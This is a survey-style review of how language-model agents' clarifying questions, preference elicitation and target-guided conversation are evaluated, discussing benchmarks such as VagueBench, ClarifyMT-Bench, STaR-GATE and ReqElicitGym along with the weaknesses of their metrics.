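When researchers know what information is missing, they can check the agent's questions against a list. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes facts from complete questions and lists them as things the agent should ask about. In one medical case, the list includes the child's exact age and vital signs. *Asking but Missing* (2026), which tests models on plain-language questions about data, applies precision and recall to such a list. Precision is the share of the model's questions that concern a decision it needed to settle, and recall is the share of those decisions that its questions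 cover. On the prompts where models failed, their questions were mostly relevant but often missed decisions, especially those that nothing in the prompt hinted at.

### The datasets before 2025

In 2018 Rao and Daumé released a dataset of clarifying questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues, 2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset for web search built from 198 search topics with 762 "facets", the different things a person might want to know. For example, two people who search for "dinosaur" may want completely different pages. Crowdworkers wrote clarifying questions and answered them as somebody interested in each facet, producing over 10,000 question-answer pairs. A system picks a question, adds the recorded answer to the query and searches again,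 and the question is scored by how much the search results improve. Choosing the best question every time raised the rate at which the top result was relevant by over 170%.

Every Qulac topic was ambiguous or had several facets, so the dataset was little use for testing when a system should not ask a question. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) added that decision in a competition called ClariQ. Systems had to score each request from 1 to 4 for how much it needed clarification and then choose a question from a bank. The organisers also planned to have people rate the questions separately for relevance and naturalness. In their example, a user mentions Zurich zoo and the system asks whether they want to know how many elephants it has. The question is relevant because the user does want to know that, but it is a very unnatural thing to ask.

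Min, Michael and colleagues (*AmbigQA*, 2020) took 14,042 questions from an existing question-answering test and found that over half were ambiguous. In their task, a system lists every plausible answer with a rewritten question for each, without asking the user anything. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides clarification questions for 5,653 ambiguous items.

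Abg-CoQA covers ambiguous questions in conversations about a text passage. Guo and colleagues found 994 ambiguous questions among 8,615, partly by hiding earlier turns from the annotators. Their best system for detecting them reached 30.0% precision and 19.5% recall, for an F1 of 23.6%. If the test questions were ambiguous as often as those in the whole dataset, calling them all ambiguous would have given an F1 of about 21%. The labels were also unreliable. On 68 questions that two people labelled, Cohen's kappa was only 0.26. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

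*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 queries in eight categories, from pronouns with no referent to invented entities that no model could know. The paper tested five models with the same kinds of prompt as the 2023 prompting study of ChatGPT and Vicuna. ChatGPT did best, with 54% accuracy, but guessing would give about 50% on a balanced test. The smaller models called most queries ambiguous. On ambiguous pronouns, two of them scored 50.00% accuracy and 33.33% F1. A model that gives every query the same label would get those scores if F1 is averaged over "ambiguous" and "clear". If F1 is calculated only for "ambiguous", as in Abg-CoQA, a model that always chose that label would score 67%. F1 scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the mix of queries is the same.

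### How VagueBench works

These datasets mostly cover requests with several possible readings. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues) introduces a benchmark, VagueBench, that also covers requests with missing information. VagueBench starts from over 100,000 queries sent to a commercial AI assistant. Filters remove queries that are unsafe, depend on earlier messages or leave out key details, which leaves 4,930 "seeds", about 5% of the total. Language models then annotate each seed with its intents (what the user wants done) and its details (how they want it done). Seeds have 1.36 intents and 4.63 details on average.

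A language model then makes each seed vague in two steps. It first weakens the words that show what the user wants done but keeps every detail, which produces the intent-vague version. For example, a request to summarise an article becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The model then removes most of the details too, which produces the fully vague version, "Help me work on this article". On average, the intent-vague version keeps 77% of the original information and the fully vague version keeps 19%. The researchers can tell exactly what is missing by comparing each version with its seed.

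A simulated user, played by the model GLM-5.1, has the missing information and reveals an item only if the agent's question matches that item in meaning. If a question matches two items, the user reveals both. If it matches none, the user replies with something like "you decide for me". The conversation ends when the agent answers, when it has recovered every item, or after ten turns.

The benchmark has three scores. The ask rate is the share of queries on which a model judge labels the agent's first reply as a question. The information acquisition rate (IAR) is the number of hidden intents and details that the agent recovers, $|I_{\text{acq}}|$ and $|D_{\text{acq}}|$, per turn spent asking:

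$$\text{IAR} = \frac{|I_{\text{acq}}| + |D_{\text{acq}}|}{\max(T, 1)}$$

It covers only the conversations in which the agent asked. Answer coverage compares the final answer with the full list of intents and details, using the same F1 formula as above. Here recall falls when the answer leaves out something the user wanted, and precision falls when it includes an assumption the user did not state.

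### One query worked through

One simulated user wants a few recommendations for Japanese restaurants near University Avenue in Palo Alto. The restaurant should suit a business meal, cost around $120 per person and ideally have a private room. The agent sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food", so five items are hidden: the wish for recommendations, the area, the occasion, the budget and the room. Suppose the full list also includes the city and the cuisine, for a total of seven items.

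An agent might handle the query like this:

1. It asks whether the user wants restaurant recommendations, and the user says yes. That recovers one item.
2. It asks about the occasion and the budget together and recovers two more.
3. It asks about allergies. Nothing on the hidden list matches, so the user says they have no particular preference.
4. It recommends restaurants that suit a business meal at $120 a head, and assumes a party of two.

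The agent asked first, so the query counts towards its ask rate. It recovered three items in three turns, so its IAR is 1. Its answer covered five of the seven items and added one unsupported assumption, so recall is 5/7, precision is 5/6 and coverage is 0.77.

An agent that immediately listed some popular sushi bars would cover the city, the cuisine and, by guessing correctly, the wish for recommendations. If it also assumed a casual meal and a low budget, its coverage would be 0.50. Its ask rate would be zero, and it would have no IAR.

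The IAR gives higher scores to agents that ask several questions in one message. A message asking about all five hidden items would score 5, although a real user might dislike being asked so much at once. The IAR also gives every item equal credit, so learning that the user wants a private room counts as much as learning that they want a restaurant at all.

### What the models did

Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested seven models on all three versions of 250 seeds. The highest rate of asking for clarification on either kind of vague query was 10.8%, by GPT-5.4 on the fully vague queries. It asked on only 1.6% of the intent-vague ones. The four open models, which ranged from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, never exceeded 3.6%, and size made no consistent difference.

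The researchers then tried to get one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask more questions. They used a prompt that encouraged this, a method called UoT that has the model assess its uncertainty before replying, and two kinds of training.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Ask rate, intent-vague | Ask rate, fully vague | Ask rate, complete | IAR, fully vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
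| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| With prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| With UoT | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Zhang, Bao and colleagues take the prompt's effect as evidence that the model could already elicit information but was suppressing the ability. This is only partly convincing, because the prompted model asked for clarification on a larger share of the complete queries than of the intent-vague ones. The prompt made it more likely to ask, but no better at distinguishing when to ask. If half of the queries were intent-vague and half complete, its precision would be 47%, slightly worse than choosing at random, compared with 94% for DialogGRPO.

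Other tests of models without special training show the same weakness. When Li and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B choose between asking and answering, it asked on 33% of ambiguous financial questions and 41% of clear ones. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what a speaker is referring to. In that test, a model without special training asked on 26% of ambiguous cases and 52% of those that needed no question. A benchmark with only ambiguous requests would not have shown that these models ask more often when the request is clear.

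The IAR needs to be read together with the ask rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an IAR of 0.80 on fully vague queries, as high as that of the model trained by imitation, but it asked in only nine of those conversations (3.6%).

### How the training teaches a model to stop

DialogGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. It works from conversations prepared in advance:

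1. At each point in a conversation, GLM-5.1, which can see the hidden items, writes several possible questions.
2. The simulated user answers each one, and the researchers record what it reveals.
3. Conversations that have uncovered the same items merge, because the agent knows the same things in each.
4. A path ends when the agent has everything, when a model judges that it knows enough to answer well, or when it reaches a maximum length.

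A path of $L$ questions earns its final answer coverage minus a charge $\lambda$ for each question:

$$R_{\text{path}} = F_1 - \lambda L$$

Each question then gets a reward equal to the average reward of sampled paths that continue from it, plus a bonus for the number of items it reveals, up to a cap. A question that reveals nothing gets the average future value at that point in the conversation, minus $\lambda$.

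Suppose the restaurant agent has every detail except the private room. For illustration, take $\lambda = 0.05$ and a bonus of 0.1 per item. Asking about the room brings coverage to 1 and gets a reward of 1.1, while asking about allergies gets about 0.95. The training method standardises rewards only among questions at the same point, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The room question therefore scores +1 and the allergy question −1. To get each question's weight in training, the method divides its score by a constant and takes the exponential. If the constant is 1, the room question gets about seven times the weight of the allergy question.

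The researchers give three reasons why the model asks few questions when a query is already complete. The penalty for each question favours short conversations, and the prepared paths contain no questions after the point where the agent knows enough. They also argue that comparing the possible questions discourages asking when all of them would gain little. The formula doesn't obviously do this. If all the questions at a point are equally useless, each scores 0 and gets a weight of 1, the same as an average question anywhere else. The comparison could discourage asking only if one of the options were to answer instead.

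The comparison also seems to matter less here. The version trained only to imitate the best paths asked for clarification on 6.4% of complete queries, against 5.2% for DialogGRPO, a difference of three queries out of 250. Most of the restraint probably comes from examples in which the agent answers because it has enough information.

Li and colleagues train a model with a reward based directly on its decision to ask or answer. The model gains a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request and loses the same amount for answering an ambiguous request straight away or questioning a clear one. Answering a clear request earns no bonus. After training, the model asked about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. This method requires a label for every training request showing whether it is ambiguous. VagueBench needs no separate labelling step because its requests are made vague as part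 of building the benchmark.

### How far the VagueBench results reach

The vague queries are artificial. The filter that selects seeds discards real messages such as "Shanghai restaurants" because they leave out too much, and the benchmark then creates similar ones. This makes exact scoring possible, but a model could learn to recognise rewritten queries instead of noticing missing information. Results on AmbigQA, where the ambiguity was in the original questions, give some sign of this. The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of ambiguous questions there, up from 1.1%. Its F1 of 26.3% implies that about a third of its clarifying questions were about items that were not ambiguous. Gemma3-27B did better with the same training, asking on 34.4% of ambiguous questions, but this is still far below 88%.

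The simulated user is also unusually helpful. It has fixed wishes, answers every matching question truthfully and never loses patience. For this reason, Zhang, Bao and colleagues accept that their gains are probably an upper bound. GLM-5.1 both wrote the training questions and played the user in the test, so the trained model may have learned to ask in the way this user understands best. All the queries are in English and come from one assistant, whose users mostly wanted advice or information. Only 1.5% of the seeds are requests to carry out a task, where acting on a wrong guess may do more damage.

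It is harder to tell whether a question is always the right reply. Two annotators judged 100 vague queries, and both thought that at least 96% of them called for a question. But they could see the complete query alongside the vague one, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only "five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" would probably guess that the user wanted a summary, and would usually be right.

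The scoring makes this worse by treating a mixed reply as an answer. If an agent lists four Japanese restaurants at different prices and then asks about the budget, the judge must label the reply "answer", and the agent gets no credit for asking. For many people, the mixed reply would be the best response to "Palo Alto Japanese food", since they get something useful immediately and can still narrow the choice.

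Answer coverage is a partial check because it doesn't reward a model merely for asking. On intent-vague queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 while asking on 8.8% of them, and the DialogGRPO model scored 0.64 while asking on 88.4%. Asking far more often gave the DialogGRPO model only a small advantage over a stronger model that mostly guessed. The gap was wider on fully vague queries, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 and the DialogGRPO model scored 0.67.

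Some of the improvement over the original Qwen model can't come from asking questions, because training also raised coverage on complete queries, where there was nothing to find out, from 0.58 to 0.74. Coverage rose about as much on intent-vague queries, from 0.49 to 0.64. The trained model may just write answers that address more of what the user mentioned. Coverage rose nearly twice as much on fully vague queries, so the questions probably did help there.

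### Conversations that need several questions

VagueBench calculates its ask rate from the agent's first reply, and its user always cooperates. Luo and colleagues test what happens when the user doesn't. They wrote 1,020 ambiguous queries with matching clarifying questions, mostly using language models, and continued each one with six types of simulated user, giving 6,120 conversations. The agent should answer the query if the user clarifies precisely or refuses to clarify, and ask again if the user's reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

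All the opening queries in ClarifyMT-Bench are ambiguous, so a model's first-turn accuracy is the share of queries on which it asks for clarification. This ranged from 53% to 89% across ten models, whereas none of the seven unmodified models exceeded 10.8% on VagueBench. The models and queries differ, but the instructions may explain much of the gap. ClarifyMT-Bench has the model decide between asking and answering, while the basic VagueBench prompt only tells it to be a helpful assistant.

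Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-2.5-72B were both right about 75% of the time after the user replied, but they made opposite mistakes. Claude asked again in 95% of conversations with vague users, but also in 63% of those where the user had just given a precise answer. Qwen correctly answered 94% of the precise users but asked only 68% of the vague ones again. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking 85% of the time when users refused to clarify.

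Luo and colleagues conclude that models answer too early and get worse as conversations go on. These figures make the first claim look too general, and the decline may come largely from how they scored later turns. In their breakdown by type of ambiguity, each of the ten models has a second-turn accuracy within one percentage point of its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its accuracy after the user's reply. For OpenAI's o3, 71.8% times 64.2% is 46.1%, the published figure. A conversation therefore appears to count as correct on the second turn only if the model got both turns right. Under that rule, scores will usually fall even if the model's decisions get no worse.

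*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures stopping more strictly. Most of its 5,251 problems, which cover logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge, have a known number $k$ of missing facts that together settle the answer. For example, if the hidden animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, a question about gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the turtle also takes questions about feathers and eggs. So $k = 3$, the number of facts needed in the worst case.

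Huang and colleagues' main score is final sufficiency, which measures whether the facts the model gathered leave only one possible answer, whatever answer it then gives. This matters because models can guess well. On an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters was right in roughly 60–70% of cases before asking any questions. Huang and colleagues also run each problem with every possible hidden answer, so a model gains no advantage by always guessing the most likely one.

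When asked how many facts were missing from incomplete logic problems, the models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, but they tended to underestimate the number. With two facts missing, their answers were too low over four times as often as too high, and no model identified the exact pair more than 40% of the time. In conversation, the models often stopped before they had enough information. For 12 of the 14 models, a poor first question made little difference if the second was useful. These conversations gathered enough information about as often as those with a useful first question, within five percentage points.

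To show whether a model stops asking too early, a test needs many problems that require more than one question. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one training run settled into asking a single question before answering in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. It still earned a reward of 0.881, not far below the 0.918 average of a method that asked the right number more often. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each model with a reference policy for asking and answering, and scores how much value the model loses by departing from it. Models with similar final accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they asked and when they stopped.

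## How is eliciting user preferences measured?

Most measures of preference elicitation come from conversational recommendation, in which a system talks with a user to find a product, film or restaurant they will like. *Towards Conversational Search and Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the field's usual scheme, "System Ask, User Respond". Its system searches for products on Amazon. At each turn it predicts which attribute to ask about, and it shows results once it is confident enough. Later systems also choose at each turn between asking and recommending. *Estimation-Action-Reflection* (2020) describes one that reranks the items and attributes whenever the user likes an attribute it asks about, and adjusts its estimates when the user rejects a recommendation.

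Deng and colleagues list the usual metrics:

- The hit ratio, HR@k,t, measures how often the correct next attribute is among the system's top $k$ guesses at turn $t$.
- The success rate, SR@t, is the share of conversations with a successful recommendation by turn $t$.
- Average turns, AT, is the mean length of a conversation.

Only the hit ratio scores the system's question, by checking whether it asks about the single attribute treated as correct. Researchers usually generate the test conversations from product reviews or purchase logs. If the next attribute in the generated conversation is screen size, a question about battery life counts as a miss, even if its answer would have narrowed the choice more.

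The other two metrics mostly measure the recommendation, and a system can succeed without asking any questions. *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types* (2025) includes a baseline, Abs Greedy, that only recommends items and learns from each rejection. The test in *Rethinking Conversational Recommendations* (2022) allows a system to recommend ten items per turn for ten turns, so one that never asked a question could show the user 100 items. Average turns penalizes every question equally, whether it was useful or wasted.

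### Who the simulated user is, and what counts as success

The simulated users in these tests have very simple preferences. *Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items* (2020) assumes that a person who chose an item wants every attribute of that item. Someone who once went to a noisy restaurant with good tacos would become a simulated user who wants noise. *Rethinking Conversational Recommendations* calls this assumption unrealistic. Its own simulated user says yes to an attribute only if it appears in both the item's list of attributes and a separate list of that user's preferences. But the researchers draw both lists at random, so the preferences aren't coherent in the way a real person's would be.

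Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, also object to the idea of a single correct item. In ReDial, a widely used collection of conversations about films, over 80% of the expected recommendations consist of one item, although people seldom look for one particular film. They cite an earlier study that found a negligible correlation between users' satisfaction and Recall@10, the share of correct items in a system's top ten. They propose dividing what the user gains from a conversation by the time and effort it takes, such as the number of turns or the waiting time.

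*A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026) uses one such metric, reward per dialogue length, which gives 1 point for each recommendation the user likes and 0.5 for each relevant one they have already seen, then divides the total by the number of turns. A ten-turn conversation with one of each scores 0.15. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommenders with simulated users, divides the number of accepted recommendations by the number of turns, so the same conversation would score 0.1 if the user accepted only the film they hadn't already seen.

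The re-evaluation found that systems with similar accuracy on their top recommendation could receive quite different rewards. Reward is closer to what users care about, but it is still a poor measure of how well a system asks questions. ReDial's conversations are recordings, so every system gets the same number of turns however good its questions are.

A few researchers score the questions directly. *Generating Usage-related Questions for Preference Elicitation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) uses metrics from machine translation, and human evaluators reached consistent results. This agreement supports using the metrics to judge how well a question is written, but not how much a system learns from the answer.

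### What an answer is worth in bits

Information theory offers a way to value a question before the system recommends anything. Suppose a user wants one of eight laptops, all equally likely. The uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The expected gain from a question is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, where $X$ is the laptop and $a$ is the answer:

$$\text{gain} = H(X) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(X \mid a)$$

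If four of eight equally likely laptops have a touchscreen, asking whether the user wants one leaves four laptops either way. This reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

Now suppose that only one laptop has an 18-inch screen, and the agent asks about that. One time in eight the user says yes and the search is over. Otherwise seven laptops remain, with an uncertainty of $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits. The gain is

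$$3 - \left(\tfrac{1}{8} \times 0 + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 2.81\right) = 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

An agent whose questions always split the remaining laptops evenly needs three questions to identify the right one. An agent that asks about the laptops one at a time needs 4.4 on average and sometimes seven. However, questions should evenly split the probability rather than the number of laptops. If half of all customers buy the 18-inch model, asking about it yields a full bit of information.

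These figures assume that users know what they want and say so. If users answer wrongly 10% of the time, the touchscreen question yields only 0.53 bits, slightly less than the 18-inch question yields with perfect answers. Bits also don't measure how much a question matters to the user. A question about colour may split the laptops four and four but matter much less than one about price.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier systems that combine language models with calculations of this kind. One chooses questions for a simplified shopping task by their expected information gain. The other, OPEN, uses statistics to select a question and a language model to phrase it in ordinary language. OPEN elicited people's preferences about news articles better than either part alone, but it can only ask people to compare two options on a fixed set of features.

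### Open-ended questions

A fixed set of features makes the calculation possible but limits what the user can say. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, instead let GPT-4 decide what to ask. They called the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and ran experiments with 388 people on three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each experiment had three steps:

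1. For up to five minutes, the participant answered GPT-4's questions or, in a comparison group, wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Some participants in the articles experiment labelled existing examples instead.
2. The participant said yes or no to a set of new cases, such as particular articles.
3. GPT-4 read what the participant had written in the first step and predicted the probability that they had said yes to each case.

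The score is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 predicted an 80% chance of yes and the person said no, it scored 0.2. The researchers plotted the improvement over GPT-4's score with no information about the person against time, and took the area under the curve, which is larger when the score improves more or sooner. If two methods both improve the score by 0.10 over five minutes, one that improves steadily throughout has an area of 0.25, while one that improves steadily to 0.10 in the first minute and stays there has an area of 0.45.

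GPT-4 asked one group open-ended questions, asked another yes-or-no questions, and had a third judge cases it made up. These methods beat the written paragraph in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat it on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. Participants' answers to the test cases varied by 0.77 bits on average, where 1 bit would be an even split between yes and no, so there were differences between people to find out about.

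This design scores questions by how well the answers predict what the same person chooses afterwards, so it doesn't need a correct question or a hidden list of facts. This measure is closer to the purpose of preference elicitation than a hit ratio is.

### Training a model to elicit: STaR-GATE

Andukuri and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to ask better questions. They combined 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with 110 invented personas to get 25,500 pairs. The training worked like this:

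1. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal personalised answer to the request, called the gold response.
2. Mistral, which could not see the persona, held ten conversations of up to three turns with another model that played the persona.
3. The researchers kept the conversation that made the gold response most probable.
4. They trained the original Mistral on the questions in that conversation and on the answer that Mistral itself gave afterwards, then repeated the process with the new model.

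A conversation's score is the log probability that the original model then assigns to the gold response. This works like the measure of gain for clarification questions, but uses an invented ideal answer instead of a known correct one.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The win rate was 65% when a different model played the persona and peaked at 62% when a third model did. Training only on the questions made the answers worse, because the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

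It is not clear how much of the 72% came from better questions. In one check, Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write answers from the trained model's conversations. These won at most 57% of comparisons against answers based on the original model's own questions, and this fell to 50% after the third round. The researchers' explanation is that the original model had not learned to use the information in the conversations. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of the improvement came from using this information, which a win rate does not separate from asking better questions.

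The probability score has a similar problem. It also rose, though to a much lower level, when the answers came from the wrong persona, so some of the information the questions drew out was useful for any user.

The gold responses are also odd. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who has been exchanging mysterious letters with a stranger. Her gold response about job interviews includes the advice to expect surprising questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A question that uncovers the letters may therefore score well under this reward, even though an interview coach wouldn't need to know about them.

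### Preferences that pay off later

STaR-GATE values a question by the answer to one request. CollabLLM, a later training method, rewards a model for how well a simulated conversation goes after its response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, look beyond the conversation to the user's future tasks. For a missing preference $m$, they add up the expected improvement $\Delta U$ on each future task $\tau_k$ and subtract the cost $C$ of asking, which covers the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something personal:

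$$\text{value}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \Delta U(\tau_k; m)\right] - C(m)$$

In their example, knowing which seat a traveller likes improves each flight booking by 0.05, and asking carries a penalty of 0.15. An agent that considers only the current booking will therefore never ask. Over four bookings, however, the answer adds 0.20, so asking once gives a net gain of 0.05.

On their benchmark of simulated users with 20 tasks each, 34.4% of the preferences worth asking about within the budget were of this kind. An agent that considered only the current task learned 5.1% of them, while the new method learned 80.3%. This gap largely follows from the researchers' definition of the group as preferences that no single task justifies asking about. The better evidence is that, for users with such preferences, the new method's total net benefit was 0.263 higher.

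They also found that asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing, and so did asking about the preferences a language model rated most worth knowing. How far this applies to real users depends on the penalty for each question, which the researchers set themselves.

### Interviewing for software requirements

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find out what a client wants from a website but hasn't said. For example, a client who asks for a site that searches stocks and generates reports has left out most of what a developer needs to know. The benchmark has 101 website projects with 632 hidden requirements about how users interact with the site, what it displays and how it looks. On each turn, the model being tested either asks one question or ends the interview, which can last up to 20 turns. A GPT model plays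 the client and reveals a requirement only when asked.

A model judge sorts the questions into two kinds. A clarifying question asks about something the client has already mentioned, while a probe looks for new or more detailed information, so probes are closer to preference elicitation. A question is effective if it uncovers at least one hidden requirement. These are the results when the models asked without reasoning step by step first:

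| Model | Requirements found | Clarifying questions | Probes | Effective clarifying questions | Effective probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 23 | 414 | 4% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 7 | 109 | 29% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 16 | 144 | 25% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 24 | 275 | 5% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 19 | 238 | 6% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 15 | 142 | 7% | 39% |
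| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 12 | 118 | 4% | 33% |

Overall, the models probed about 12 times as often as they clarified, and their probes were more effective. However, effectiveness is a poor guide to coverage. Claude's probes were the most effective, but it found the fewest requirements because it asked so few questions. Reasoning first made both kinds of question more effective for all seven models, but four of them found fewer requirements. DeepSeek's interviews shrank from 11.4 turns to 5.7, and its coverage fell from 32% to 19%.

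The gap between clarifying and probing may be partly an effect of the scoring. The judge's instructions include checking probing questions against the hidden requirements, but include no such check for clarifying questions. GPT-5.2 also averaged almost 20 turns per project over 101 projects, or about 2,000 turns, but the table accounts for only 437 questions. The strong preference for probing may therefore describe only part of the interviews.

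The models uncovered about 1% or less of the client's requirements for how the site should look, although the three types of requirement were roughly equally common. A real client might not have decided yet, but the simulated client had a definite answer to give, so the models presumably failed to ask.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

Nearly all of these measures assume that the user has a fixed preference that the agent can find. Wang and colleagues represent it as a hidden profile, STaR-GATE as a persona, and the recommendation tests as the attributes of a target item. Bi, Ai and colleagues (2019), in *Conversational Product Search Based on Negative Feedback*, objected early on that shoppers may not know what their ideal item is like, especially before they have seen any. They proposed showing people a few products first and asking what was wrong with the ones they rejected.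 For example, a shopper who can't say how heavy a laptop should be may still be able to say that a particular one is too heavy.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues found signs of the same thing. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who had described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. They may have had preferences they failed to put into words, or they may have formed some while reading the articles, but we can't tell which from the scores.

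An agent's questions can also influence the preferences it is trying to learn. In the experiment about bread, one of GPT-4's open-ended questions asked how personal circumstances "such as extreme hunger or poverty" affect the ethics of stealing. The participant replied that stealing bread to survive isn't immoral. They may have already believed this, but the question had mentioned the excuse first. Multiple-choice questions suggest answers more openly. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a baseline that tells a model to offer levels such as "brief/moderate/detailed". A user who has never thought about response length may well pick the middle one. The instructions also sensibly tell the model to omit a preference from the user's profile if the user says they don't feel strongly about it.

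Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for such an influence by comparing the share of people who said yes to each test case after talking to GPT-4 with the share among those who had written a paragraph. They saw no shift. This is evidence against a large shift in one direction, but it can't rule out smaller shifts or ones that differ from person to person. If GPT-4's questions made some people stricter and others more lenient, the changes would cancel out. With about 30 people in the written group, the share for any one case also has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. Writing a paragraph may itself change what people think, so neither group shows what people would have chosen without first being asked about their preferences.

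A question that changes someone's mind can also make their next choice easier to predict, so accurate predictions of later choices don't show that the agent learned what the person already wanted. Participants could also reread their conversations while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with the conversation, but could not check whether they did.

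A better test would randomly assign people to different wordings of the same question, or to no question, and compare their choices some days later. Simulated users with fixed profiles can't replace people in this test because their preferences stay the same whatever the agent asks.

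## How is target-guided conversation measured?

In target-guided conversation, the agent starts with a target of its own, whereas an agent that elicits preferences is trying to learn something about the user. Researchers measure whether the agent leads the user to the target and how natural the conversation feels along the way.

*Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) defines the task in the form most later work follows. The target is a single word, such as "e-books", and the agent has to balance reaching it against keeping the conversation natural.

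A conversation counts as reaching its target when the agent or the user says the target word or a close synonym, so the agent gets credit even if the user brings up the subject by chance.

### Planning a topic and writing a reply

Most systems divide the work into topic planning and response generation. To lead a user from music to Blackpink, as in the earlier example, the planner might pick K-pop as the next topic, and the generator might then produce the reply "Have you tried any K-pop?"

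In the planner built by Tang, Zhao and colleagues, each new keyword must be closer in meaning to the target than the last one. With "dance" as the target, "basketball" has a closeness of 0.47 and "party" 0.62, so the agent may go from basketball to a party but not to sport in general. A model trained on ordinary chat picks the permitted word that is most likely to come next.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) objected in *TopKG* that this looks only one step ahead. Their system searches for a complete path through ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, working forwards from the opening topic and backwards from the target. It got from "game" to "revolutionary" through "action" and "rebel". It also planned a route from "mowing" to "ethicist" through "morning", "forenoon", "part" and "particular", but no conversation could plausibly follow that route, and the agent never reached "ethicist".

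### The datasets

Three datasets come up most often.

| Dataset | Conversations | Origin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGC | 9,939 in English | Existing small talk between crowdworkers | A keyword |
| DuConv | 29,858 in Chinese | Pairs of crowdworkers, one of them leading | Two linked topics about film, in order |
| TGConv | 18,878 in English | Existing small talk, filtered | The last word in a chain of linked words |

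The conversations behind TGC, the dataset from Tang, Zhao and colleagues, contain no examples of guidance because nobody was steering them. A system can still learn from them which topics follow naturally from which. DuConv, from *Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals*, does contain guidance. One worker, the leader, received a path of two topics and a set of facts about them, while the other saw only the conversation and replied. Each conversation continued until the leader had completed the path, so the dataset contains only successful guidance.

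To make TGConv, Yang and colleagues kept conversations in which a chain of words linked in ConceptNet, such as "outside", "garden", "flower", "color" and "art", runs through every message. The last word in the chain became the target. They call a target hard if it appears fewer than 800 times in the source conversations, regardless of whether the user resists.

### Scoring single turns

Researchers can score a single turn by checking whether the planner's next keyword matches what the person in the recorded conversation said. The best planner in the 2019 paper, choosing from more than 2,600 keywords, got its first guess right 12% of the time. As with the hit ratio for preference elicitation, a miss may just mean that the planner chose a different good topic.

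The DuConv paper uses human ratings of proactivity. A reply scores 1 if it introduces a relevant new topic, 0 if it introduces no new topic and −1 if the new topic is irrelevant. An agent therefore averages 0 if it never introduces a new topic, but also if only half of its new topics are relevant. The scale also doesn't measure whether the new topic is closer to the goal.

One study scored whole conversations for goal completion from 0 to 2. Full marks required covering both topics and using at least three facts, so the score mixes reaching the goal with being informative. The study's own model, which plans which facts to use, averaged 1.22, compared with 1.14 for a simpler model. However, it scored 0 in 21% of conversations, compared with 14% for the simpler model.

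### Success rates and average turns

Researchers usually score whole conversations by SR@t and average turns, as in conversational recommendation, but success means reaching the target. In most tests, a simulated user talks to the agent for up to eight turns.

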